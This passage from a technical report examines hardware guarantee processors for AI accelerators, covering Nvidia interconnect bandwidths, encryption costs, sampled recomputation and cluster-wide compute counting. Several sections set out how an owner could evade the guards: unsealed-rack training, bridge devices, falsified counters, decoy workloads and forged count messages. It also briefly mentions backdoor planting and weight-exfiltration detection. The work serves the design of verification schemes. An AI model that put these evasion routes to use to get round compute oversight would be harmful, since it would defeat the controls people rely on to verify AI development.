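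A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them, because it must also be able to stop whatever leads to the violation. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A guarantee processor at the boundary can prevent transfers, but most activity inside the accelerator is at best observable.

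No one can tell from one run alone whether a sequence of permitted messages reveals a secret, because that depends on what the messages would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as blocking all outgoing messages, but it will then block legitimate ones too.

Petrie and Aarne consider analysing workloads in advance as well as monitoring them. A developer could declare the whole computation beforehand, so that the device could reject it before any work began. But Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much the general limits on analysing a program without running it matter for AI workloads. Some models also choose their next operations according to the data, so a fixed declaration cannot describe them. The alternative is to declare each operation as it happens and check the growing record, which puts the device back within the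 scope of Schneider's theory.

### Who, how much and what for

The rules proposed for guarantee processors mostly concern who may communicate with whom, how much computation went into a result, or what the computation was for. Each kind is harder to enforce than the one before.

Communication rules are the easiest to enforce because the evidence is available at the chip's boundary. The guarantee processor needs to know which device is at the other end of a link, and it can confirm this with a key. Each guarantee processor can also check its own links without knowing what the rest of the cluster is doing. Schneider noted that rules take fewer resources to enforce, and require trust in fewer parts, when everything relevant happens at one component.

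Enforcing a rule about the amount of computation requires information about past operations, because an accelerator's output doesn't show how many operations produced it. The count must come from another source, such as the accelerator's performance counters or power use, and the untrusted chip controls some of these sources. The guarantee processors must also combine receipts from every accelerator that contributed.

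A communication rule can sometimes replace a compute rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for every device. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple eight-bit operations per second, so 1,000 of them could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. A limit of 1,000 linked accelerators therefore caps the computation in a 90-day run without counting operations, provided that the owner cannot carry results from one cluster to another. The limit also forbids larger clusters that do harmless work.

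Rules about purpose are the hardest. Petrie and Aarne list counting linked accelerators and operations among the first checks to develop. They leave for later the checks on whether a workload involves reinforcement learning (training by reward) or whether the developer ran evaluations properly. They estimate that the basic checks would take four person-years and that exploring the more sophisticated ones would take at least ten.

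The amount of evidence grows as well. Schneider expected that enforcing the rules people care about in practice would need only modest memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of operations might take about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. No single guarantee processor could keep that record for long, so many would have to share the analysis or summarise it as they go.

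Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise forbidden workloads from patterns in power use, memory and communication. The classifier will sometimes misjudge honest work, and an owner who doesn't mind being caught can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne note that disguising a workload may make it less efficient, so even an imperfect classifier is useful. An owner who fears exposure is more strongly deterred, because inspectors can rerun old logs through a better classifier years later.

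Some purposes do not change the computation. A search for security weaknesses, for example, can run identically whether it is meant for repair or attack. Schneider's test $\hat{P}$ must give two identical runs the same answer, so no monitor, however well placed, can allow one and block the other.

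## Complete mediation of the accelerator's physical connections

Whether an accelerator meets Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked depends partly on its wiring, because a guarantee processor cannot check traffic that never reaches it. Assessing this requires listing every connection through which data or instructions can enter or leave, then determining whether a small trusted processor could be placed on each one.

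### Seven connections

The table covers three generations of Nvidia accelerator, from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, the newest. The H100 speeds come from Petrie and Aarne, the Blackwell Ultra speeds from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, and the Rubin speeds from Nvidia's product page for its 72-accelerator Vera Rubin rack.

| Connection | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | What it carries | Where a guard could stand |
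|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | weights and working data | inside the accelerator's package |
| Scale-up links (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | results for accelerators in the same rack | at the chip's edge or in the switches |
| Host CPU | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s, shared by two accelerators | jobs, programs and data | at the chip's edge |
| Scale-out network | shares the PCIe link | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s | results for other racks | in the network card |
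| Management controller | low | low | low | power readings, resets | in a replacement controller |
| Debug ports | low | low | low | internal state, test commands | nowhere convenient; safer to close them |
| Firmware loading | low | low | low | code for the chip's own control processors | between the stored firmware and the chip |

The scale-out figures count traffic in both directions. Nvidia has published inconsistent figures for Rubin. A preliminary Nvidia datasheet from June 2026 gives 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. SemiAnalysis reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s. The lower figures in the table make a guard's job look slightly easier.

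The connection to the host CPU has changed the most, with its bandwidth growing fourteenfold in two generations. On an H100 server it was a fairly narrow bus. On Rubin, the CPU and the accelerators can use it to access each other's memory directly, and a guard there would have to handle twice the traffic of all of an H100's NVLink connections combined.

HBM is the fastest connection but may not need a separate guard. If the secure enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and its memory, as in the flexHEG design, data moving between them never crosses the guarded boundary. This works only while the enclosure remains intact. If the boundary were the chip itself, the guard would have to handle 19.2 TB/s of memory traffic.

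The slow connections are easy to overlook because they carry so little data, but a few bytes through a debug port could change a chip's state. Saltzer and Schroeder's version of complete mediation explicitly covers start-up and maintenance, which is when people use these ports. When loading firmware, chips with Secure Boot are meant to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

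Corrupted accelerator firmware would compromise a guard that runs on the accelerator's own control processors. It gives an attacker little new advantage against a guard outside the accelerator, because that guard is already designed for a hostile accelerator.

### Where the interlock could sit

Petrie and Aarne consider putting the interlock on the accelerator's die, in a chiplet (a small separate die in the same package), in the HBM, or in a separate component on the network. They also discuss a plug-in device, which would not be an interlock.

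A guard on the accelerator's die could mediate every connection, including the one to memory. Attackers would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. The factory would print the guard and accelerator from the same mask, so nobody could divert accelerators before the guard was fitted. The drawback is that the guard would depend on the accelerator's designer. Space near the computing circuits is also scarce, since anything placed there lengthens the route to memory.

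Putting a guarantee processor on a chiplet would leave the main die unchanged, and Rubin's layout suits this approach. According to SemiAnalysis, the circuits for Rubin's CPU link sit on one chiplet, and those for NVLink sit on a larger one at the other end of the package. Guarding both links would therefore take two guarantee processors, or one that controls both chiplets. Either design would need Nvidia's cooperation, because Nvidia decides what goes into the package.

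HBM is an attractive place for a guard because every leading accelerator uses it and few companies can make it. Today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, though Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some. A guard in HBM would be on the memory path and could inspect the model's weights directly. But accelerators also have memory on the die, so a hostile accelerator might pass data from one link to another without writing it to HBM. The guard could therefore miss the traffic that a rule about communication is meant to control.

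Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network card. Current cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Operators can also swap them, as Amazon does by fitting its own cards in its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro cards already act as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. The large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around such cards, so replacing them with a flexHEG version would be possible but costly.

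A plug-in device in a spare PCIe slot would be the least disruptive to add. It could read HBM by DMA to collect evidence, but it is not in the path of any of the seven connections, so it cannot block anything.

### The claim of an only path

Petrie and Aarne describe the interlock as "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator". This description fits their diagram of one accelerator and one interlock inside one enclosure, but it does not fit the network card.

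In a 72-accelerator rack, NVLink traffic between accelerators bypasses the network card. On Rubin, NVLink has more than six times the capacity of the scale-out network, so the card would miss most of what accelerators can send each other. Instructions also bypass the card, because they come from the host CPU over a separate link. The card therefore cannot serve as the interlock that the 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* gave as its example, in which instructions must pass through the guard before the accelerator can load them.

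An owner could also build a new route around the card. Each compute tray in an NVL72 has eight slots for PCIe drives, and some may be empty. A slot that could take a plug-in guard could presumably take an unguarded network device. The frontend network has its own switches, so guards on the backend cards would leave it unguarded. Petrie and Aarne list "bridge devices", which secretly join clusters that are supposed to be separate, among the attacks a flexHEG system would face.

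The claim can hold if "accelerator" means the whole rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 72 Rubin chips as behaving like a single accelerator, and developers use them that way. Under this definition, the network cards are at the accelerator's edge, but no rule can depend on what the chips inside the rack send one another.

Some rules would still work, such as a limit on cluster size, which only requires the guards to count racks. A limit of 1,000 accelerators would allow 13 full racks. The limit would need revising with each generation because newer chips are faster. At full speed, 1,000 Rubin chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ eight-bit operations in 90 days, roughly nine times as many as 1,000 H100s.

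### A month of training inside one rack

Suppose an owner has one Vera Rubin rack with guards only on its network cards and wants to train a model without any data crossing them. Nvidia gives the rack's peak training speed as 1,260 petaFLOPS in eight-bit arithmetic, or 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Assume that it averages 40% of this over 30 days, stops included:

$$1.26\times10^{18} \times 2.592\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \times 0.4 \approx 1.3\times10^{24}$$

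The result is proportional to the assumed utilisation. It also depends on the number format, because chips do more operations per second with fewer bits per number.

| Number format | Peak speed of the rack | Operations in 30 days at 40% | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.88 × 10¹⁷ per second | 3.0 × 10²³ | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 8-bit | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ per second | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 230 days | 6.3 years |
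| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 2.52 × 10¹⁸ per second | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 115 days | 3.1 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and Petrie and Aarne use 10²⁶ as the limit in one of their examples. In a month of eight-bit training, the rack would get 13% of the way to 10²⁵ and 1.3% of the way to 10²⁶. Guards on the network cards would still be of some use, because anyone who wanted to reach 10²⁶ within a few months would need dozens of racks working together, and most of the traffic between them would normally go through the cards.

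A single rack can still do a lot of computation unobserved. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips over 56 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links. If the two chips have the same eight-bit speed, one Rubin rack could match the peak capacity of that whole run in about 180 days. Rack capacity is also growing. In four-bit training, a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra chip, and another 3.5-fold increase would let one rack do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a month.

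The owner would not need the guarded connections for extra memory or for data. The rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at ten bytes each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A month of eight-bit training on a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore process about 2 trillion tokens, which take up around 9 TB. The owner could load these onto a few drives beforehand and carry the finished model out on another.

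Together, eight racks working this way could do 10²⁵ operations in a month. Whether they could train one large model depends on how often they must share results and whether anyone stops the owner's staff from carrying drives between racks.

### Sealing the rack

The obvious remedy is to put the whole rack in a secure enclosure so that nobody can add a network device or remove a drive. Every cable through the enclosure wall would need a guard, including the frontend and management connections. The traffic there would be easier to handle than at the edge of each chip. Nvidia lists 32.4 TB/s of network bandwidth for the whole rack, compared with 216 TB/s for NVLink.

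Sealing the rack does not stop the month of training, but the finished model then has to pass a guard on its way out. The guard could assume that each output used all the computation the rack could have done since its memory was last wiped. For a Rubin rack, that is up to 6.5 × 10²⁴ four-bit operations a month. This estimate needs little more than a trustworthy clock, which Petrie and colleagues list among the few things a guard could rely on even if none of the accelerator's reports could be trusted. The estimate would be far too high for an owner who had spent the month serving customers, and it would not stop a forbidden use whose results looked like ordinary answers to users.

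Maintenance is a bigger problem. In Meta's Llama 3 run, hardware faults caused at most about 360 interruptions in 54 days across 16,000 accelerators. At that rate, a group of 72 accelerators would have a fault roughly once a month. Many faults may need only a restart, and newer hardware may be more reliable, but technicians would still have to open some racks. Nvidia is designing for this kind of servicing. Its datasheet advertises cable-free trays that are 18 times faster to assemble and service than Blackwell's, and switch trays that operators can replace while the rack keeps running.

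Petrie and Aarne suggest building spare accelerators into the enclosure so that the system keeps working after a few fail. They note that this suits the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, better than Google's TPUs, which form a grid where one failed chip disrupts other chips' routes. But someone who defeats one NVL72 enclosure gets 72 accelerators.

### Making the switches trusted nodes

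The other remedy is to put guards in the NVLink switches. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues mentioned guards on network switches, inside a server-sized enclosure, as an alternative to a guard on every accelerator. In an NVL72, all NVLink traffic between accelerators goes through nine switches, so there are far fewer places to guard.

Each of those places carries a lot of traffic. StorageReview gives 130 TB/s for NVLink across a Blackwell Ultra rack, or about 14 TB/s for each of nine switches. A small processor could not examine that much data closely, but it might control which ports can exchange data and sample some of the traffic.

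Switches can also compute on the data they forward. A technique called SHARP lets them add up accelerators' partial results in transit, which Nvidia says cuts congestion by up to 50% for such operations. A switch cannot usefully add numbers under ordinary encryption. As Petrie and Aarne point out, if the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the switch has to decrypt it, add the numbers and encrypt the result. It would need keys for all the traffic it handles, which would make it a valuable target.

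Guarded switches would also leave the host CPU's link uncovered, so the rack would still need some kind of enclosure. Some systems have no switch to guard. Nvidia's four-accelerator NVL4, for example, connects its chips with an NVLink bridge.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

A guard can control communication without controlling the cables if it controls the encryption. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for distributing the encryption keys has seven steps. Suppose there are three accelerators, A, B and C, each with its own guarantee processor.

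1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which. Here A may send to B and C, and B may send to C.
2. Each guarantee processor works out its own recipients from this declaration. A's list is B and C.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, which anyone may know and which serve to encrypt messages that only the recipient can open. It can ask an outside authority, which may attach limits on time or bandwidth and sends back the keys with a certificate of approval. Or it can look the keys up in a table on the device.
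4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing traffic.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and may check that the sender has approval.
7. Each recipient loads the key into the hardware that decrypts its incoming traffic.

The choice in the third step is partly political. If devices must ask an authority, the authority learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. A treaty might require this disclosure, but owners might resent it. Local tables avoid the reporting, but someone has to compile them, normally the manufacturer. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

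The protocol works only if the unguarded routes are closed. If the guards are on the network cards and the operator has approved B but not C, B can decrypt the data and pass it to C over NVLink. In practice, giving a key to one accelerator in an unsealed rack makes the data available to all 72 accelerators in the rack.

Petrie and Aarne gave each sender a single session key because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. If 72 accelerators all exchange data, this scheme needs 72 keys, while a separate key for each sender-recipient pair would require 5,112. With separate keys, a device would also have to encrypt the same message up to 71 times.

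The weakness of this choice is that an attacker who compromises C can read whatever A sends to B, even if C was never meant to receive it, and can send B forged messages that appear to come from A. A forged message might understate how much computation went into a result. In a rack where every accelerator sends to every other, one compromised device would hold every accelerator's keys.

The occasional signatures that Petrie and Aarne suggest would expose the forgery, but only after B had received it and perhaps used it. Signing more often shortens the delay but takes more work. Signing also doesn't protect against eavesdropping, which leaves the messages unchanged.

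### What encryption costs

The usual objection to encrypting everything is the amount of computation it takes. Petrie and Aarne estimate this for AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and detects changes to it. With a 256-bit key, AES puts each byte through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations in total. Authentication, which detects the changes, adds about 25 more, for 75 operations per byte. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit integer operations an H100 can do each second.

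| Traffic encrypted | Speed | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

These agree with their answers of about 3%, 11% and 0.5%, but the formula printed for PCIe is wrong. It repeats the 3,000 GB/s from the HBM line, which would give 11%. The correct calculation is

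$$\frac{128\times10^{9}\times75}{1.98\times10^{15}} \approx 0.5\%$$

so the error is in the formula and not in the conclusion. The 2024 report also arrived at 3% for NVLink, using 60 operations per byte and leaving out authentication.

The method gives odd results on newer chips. According to Nvidia's datasheet, Rubin performs only 250 trillion eight-bit integer operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's figure, because Nvidia has put its effort into other number formats. By that measure, encrypting Rubin's NVLink traffic would take 90% of the chip, but it would take 1.3% if measured against the chip's eight-bit floating-point speed. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the real overhead, because no sensible designer would encrypt this traffic on the main computing circuits.

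Whether the guard can encrypt a connection depends mainly on how much dedicated encryption hardware that takes. A modern network card can encrypt 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, each way. Rubin's NVLink figure covers both directions, so encrypting it would take the equivalent of about 15 such cards for each accelerator, while encrypting HBM would take nearly 100. NVLink encryption looks achievable, and Nvidia already advertises protection for data on NVLink across the whole Rubin rack. Encrypting memory looks much harder, which is another reason to keep memory inside the enclosure.

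Delay may be less of a problem than data volume. AES-GCM lets the hardware generate the keystream before the data arrives and then combine the two almost instantly. But the authentication code arrives after the data, so the receiver must either use the data unverified or wait for the code and lose some of the speed.

### Checking only some of the traffic

If the guard lacks the hardware to encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample. Two guards share a secret key and a secret random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code. The others carry a fake one, so an outsider cannot tell which codes are genuine. The receiving guard checks only some of the genuine codes, so even an attacker with a guard of its own cannot be sure whether a particular change would be noticed.

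The guards also have to hide which blocks they are checking. The encryption hardware should run constantly, because pauses would reveal the pattern of checks. A guard that finds a forgery should respond after an unpredictable delay, or the attacker could use the response to test which changes get through. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues warned that schemes built on random challenges are probably more complex and more open to unexpected attacks.

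Suppose that one block in 100 carries a genuine code and the receiver checks half of those. An attacker who alters $k$ blocks escapes notice with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{k}$$

which is 99.5% for one block, 37% for 200 blocks and 0.7% for 1,000. If blocks are 4 kilobytes, a gigabyte contains about 250,000 of them. An owner who tried to feed in results from an unapproved accelerator would be caught almost immediately, but one who altered a single message about how many operations had been performed would almost certainly get away with it. Petrie and Aarne propose always authenticating such high-priority messages.

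Sampling does not seem to satisfy Anderson's requirement of complete mediation, even though every block passes through the guard, because the guard inspects only the blocks it picks at random, and letting the others through is not a check. Sampling also detects violations only after they start, so it would matter to an overt adversary only if the guard then shut the accelerator down.

Sampling also gives up secrecy, because the data travels unencrypted. Any device on the network can read it, including devices the operator didn't declare or the authority didn't approve. The guards might notice when an unapproved accelerator sends its results back, but they could not stop a copy of the model from reaching it.

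## What a guarantee processor can know about computation inside the accelerator

A guarantee processor cannot determine from an accelerator's output how much computation produced it, since a gigabyte of numbers might take a second or a week to compute. It needs other evidence to enforce a rule about the amount of computation, and most of that evidence comes from the chip it is checking.

### Evidence that passes through the accelerator

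Petrie and Aarne list five sources of evidence that a guarantee processor could use. How far it can rely on each depends on the components the evidence passes through, since any untrusted component could change the evidence.

| Evidence | What supplies it | How an owner could mislead the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents, read by DMA | the accelerator's own circuits, over PCIe | return false contents |
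| Instructions | the host CPU, over a link the guard may control | have the accelerator run something else |
| Performance counters | the accelerator | report a lower number |
| Power use | sensors on the board | tamper with the sensors, or pad the workload |
| Traffic with other devices | the guard's own interlock | send data whose origin the guard cannot tell |

Memory is the richest source of information about the computation, because it holds the model's weights and intermediate results. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM by DMA. But the accelerator itself fetches the data and sends it back, so a hostile one could keep a harmless model in one part of its memory and show only that. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might also falsify the data as it crosses the PCIe bus, since it passes through several components. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing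 mode, which protects customers' data, blocked such reads.

Instructions reach the accelerator as kernels, small programs that the host CPU tells it to run. A guard on the host link can read each kernel before the accelerator does. The kernels are good evidence of what the host requested, but they are a record of what happened only if the accelerator can be trusted to follow instructions. El-Hadedy's gate relied on the same assumption.

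Performance counters are the most convenient source of information about the computation because they can give the number of operations directly. They are also the least reliable if the chip is hostile, because the chip itself would produce the counts.

Power use is hard to falsify without physical tampering, but it is a poor measure of how many operations a chip has done. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 48 H100s for about a month. The chips drew about half their maximum power on average but did only about 5% of the useful arithmetic they theoretically could. An estimate that assumed operations rise in proportion to power would have been about ten times too high.

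The guard can trust traffic data more than any other evidence because it collects that data itself. The data shows what moved between devices but not how much computation produced it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several sources of information, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. This helps most when the sources are independent. Memory reads and performance counters both depend on the accelerator, so corrupted firmware might falsify both at once. A power sensor inside the secure enclosure is much less precise, but the accelerator does not control it.

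### Declaring the compute graph

A guarantee processor can check a specific claim about what the accelerator did more easily than it can work this out from scratch. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that developers declare a compute graph, which records the operations that produced each chunk of data and the data each operation used.

Each entry would describe one operation on blocks of memory, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer to another accelerator. It would include the dimensions of the data and the number format. For example, an entry might record that the accelerator multiplied two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 eight-bit numbers and stored the result in a certain block. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes about 2*n*³ operations, so the guard could calculate from the entry that this step took about 137 billion operations.

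The list of permitted operations could be fairly short, because accelerators are specialised machines. Petrie and Aarne also consider letting developers describe operations in a general-purpose language such as C, but that would need more care over security.

A developer could declare the graph in advance only if the work were predictable. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which the data determines which parts of the model process each token, so the developer would have to declare each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of logging, with automatic checks, would be the most significant breakthrough a flexHEG project could make. They estimate that the description language and checking system would take 20 person-years, and tools to translate existing kernels into that language another four.

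If an accelerator runs ten kernels a second and each takes a kilobyte to describe, its record grows by 10 kilobytes a second and reaches about 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which an ordinary drive could hold. But a million accelerators working on one model would together produce 10 gigabytes a second, which Petrie and Aarne note is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

### Recomputing a random sample

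Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor check the developer's declaration by recomputing a randomly chosen part of each operation and comparing the results. Matrix multiplication suits this well because each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The processor therefore needs to read only a few rows and columns to recompute a small block of the result.

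A guarantee processor as powerful as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors could recheck at most 1/192 of the work. If it rechecks a random fraction $q$ of the blocks and $k$ blocks are false, the chance that it finds at least one false block is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| False blocks | Chance of detection at *q* = 1/192 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 133 | 50% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

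These odds are good enough for a rule about the amount of computation, because an owner trying to disguise a large training run would have to falsify far more than 1,000 blocks. They are much worse for a rule about what a model learned. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone can use only a few data points to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A sampled check could easily miss it.

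The guarantee processor can improve its chance of detecting false results by spreading its checks across operations. If each operation produces 192 blocks and the processor recomputes one randomly chosen block from every operation, it is certain to detect an operation whose blocks are all false. An operation with only one false block still has just a 1 in 192 chance of being detected.

The calculation assumes that the accelerator cannot predict which blocks the guard will check. A secure random number generator is not enough, because the guard's DMA request reveals which block is being checked, and the accelerator could then compute the right answer and send it back.

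Researchers who audit training on other people's machines have dealt with this by making the operator commit to its results first. In *OVIG* (2026), the operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its results before the protocol chooses which intervals of the training run to check. The choice depends partly on a random value generated after the operator commits. *SciCheck* (2026) uses the same order and arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many fingerprints into one short "root". Anyone holding the root can later confirm that a piece of data was in the original set and has not been changed.

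A guarantee processor could require a root from the accelerator before choosing its blocks. An accelerator showing it a decoy workload would then have to do most of the decoy's computation. However, when Donaghy and colleagues fingerprinted their model's state at every training step, the fingerprinting took about six seconds per step and cut the 48-chip cluster's speed by 22%. They ran it on the host CPUs and expect the overhead nearly to disappear once the accelerators do it.

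The other assumption is that the inputs are genuine. A recomputed block can be a correct product of two matrices that were fabricated on the accelerator. Each input must therefore be traced to the output of another declared operation or to data that the interlock has authenticated. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It divides the work into a grid, with groups of the model's layers along one side and groups of training steps along the other, and records only the values at the edges of each cell. An auditor can recompute the inside of a cell and check that the values leaving one group of layers match those entering the next. Data from outside the cluster remains a problem because it could hide the results of earlier computation.

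### Work that nobody declared

Even with committed results and honest inputs, recomputation confirms only the work the developer declared. An accelerator could do that work correctly and use its spare capacity for something else.

Accelerators usually run well below their theoretical speed, so a guarantee processor would find it hard to distinguish ordinary inefficiency from hidden work. For comparison with their own system, Donaghy and colleagues ran the same training task with standard, well-optimised software, which reached 40% of the chips' theoretical speed on eight H100s and 27% on 48. Some of the unused capacity is lost while chips wait for data, so an attacker could not use all of it without slowing the declared job. Hidden work also needs memory and power, which the guarantee processor could check.

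Tests of inference, the running of a finished model, have a related weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses methods that compare the internal values a model produced when it first processed a text with those from a rerun. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and produce matching values, so a match does not prove that the model wrote the text.

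Rinberg and colleagues instead fix the random seed used to choose each token, so a trusted server can repeat the choice as well as the arithmetic. Checking text can also be faster than generating it, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process existing text all at once, typically at three to ten times the throughput.

### When two honest chips disagree

Recomputation also has to allow for honest chips getting different answers. Computers round most results to fit a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic:

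$$65504\times1 + 1\times0.001 - 65504\times1 + 1\times0.001$$

For a calculation whose correct answer is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0. A guarantee processor that treated every mismatch as cheating would report that one of these chips had falsified its result.

The differences come partly from software, which chooses different methods for different chips, and partly from the circuits that multiply matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that these circuits cut off digits differently across generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's general-purpose circuits produce identical results across generations, but Badash and colleagues report that the specialised matrix circuits are at least ten times faster for some calculations.

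The guard could imitate the accelerator's rounding exactly. Badash and colleagues worked out the rounding rules of three generations of Nvidia chips by running carefully chosen numbers through them. The H100's generation, for example, adds 16 products in one stage, while the A100's does so in two. Their simulator, running on a CPU, matched the chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They have not yet used it on a whole model, and the guard must know which type of GPU did the original work.

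They also argue that a slow simulation is acceptable because an auditor needs to repeat a computation only once. A guarantee processor would have to repeat its share continuously while the accelerator ran, so if simulating the rounding takes extra work, the processor will recheck less than 1/192 of the blocks.

Another solution is to make the accelerator's arithmetic reproducible. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this by fixing the order of operations. Donaghy and colleagues used it for their training run, and anyone can replay any step on an Nvidia GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits. But training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 chips. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept 20% extra cost if there were high-level support for the scheme, and much less without it.

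The guard could instead tolerate small differences, but it would need to know how often honest machines disagree. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) had four language models generate text and then replayed the same requests with the same random seeds. Even with no cheating, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one difference.

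Most mismatches occurred where two tokens were almost equally likely, so a mismatch elsewhere was more suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend measuring the normal mismatch rate separately for each deployment. A guard that can shut down an accelerator would need this calibration, and might need to repeat it after a software update. The accelerator's owner would know roughly how many mismatches the guard allowed, and could try to keep its cheating within that margin.

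### Where the recomputing happens

Most of this research assumes a checker with as much computing power as the machine that did the original work. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a small fine-tuning job on a model with seven billion parameters took 363 seconds. The audit replayed 34 training steps, some more than once, in about 145 seconds (40% of the training time), using more than 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. A small guarantee processor could not replay whole training steps, so it would have to check fragments of individual operations.

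Guarantee processors could also leave the recomputing to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets. The guarantee processors would only need to keep trustworthy records of what to rerun, so they would be simpler. But rival states would have to agree on a trusted facility, which is the kind of third party that flexHEG was supposed to replace.

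### Counting operations across a cluster

Suppose for now that each guard knows how many operations its own accelerator has done. The guards still have to combine their counts across the cluster. Petrie and Aarne's method gives each interlock a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data:

1. Each accelerator is switched off for long enough to lose everything in its memory, then switched on again.
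2. The interlock creates a new random session identifier for its accelerator and sets that accelerator's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the message.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

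| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000.

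Keeping the higher count works because an accelerator's count never goes down during a session, so the higher number is always more recent. If A had done another 500 operations while waiting for B, A's log would show 2,500 and B's message would show 2,000 for A, so A's interlock would keep 2,500. For the same reason, an attacker gains nothing by resending an old message with a low count.

However, the rule creates a risk of sabotage. If someone compromised one guard and made it report an enormous count, the false entry would spread to every accelerator that used its data and stay in their logs. This could push a whole cluster over its limit.

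The method is deliberately cautious and counts every operation that could have influenced a result. If an accelerator had spent a month serving customers, that month's operations would count toward its next training run unless the owner first switched it off. The method can also miss relevant work. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an accelerator that makes many failed attempts at generating training material and sends on only the successes. Operations after an accelerator's last message do not appear in any other log.

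The logs are small enough for very large clusters. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count, so a million accelerators would need about 28 megabytes. That adds little to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another, but it would add 28% to a 100-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of accelerators if necessary.

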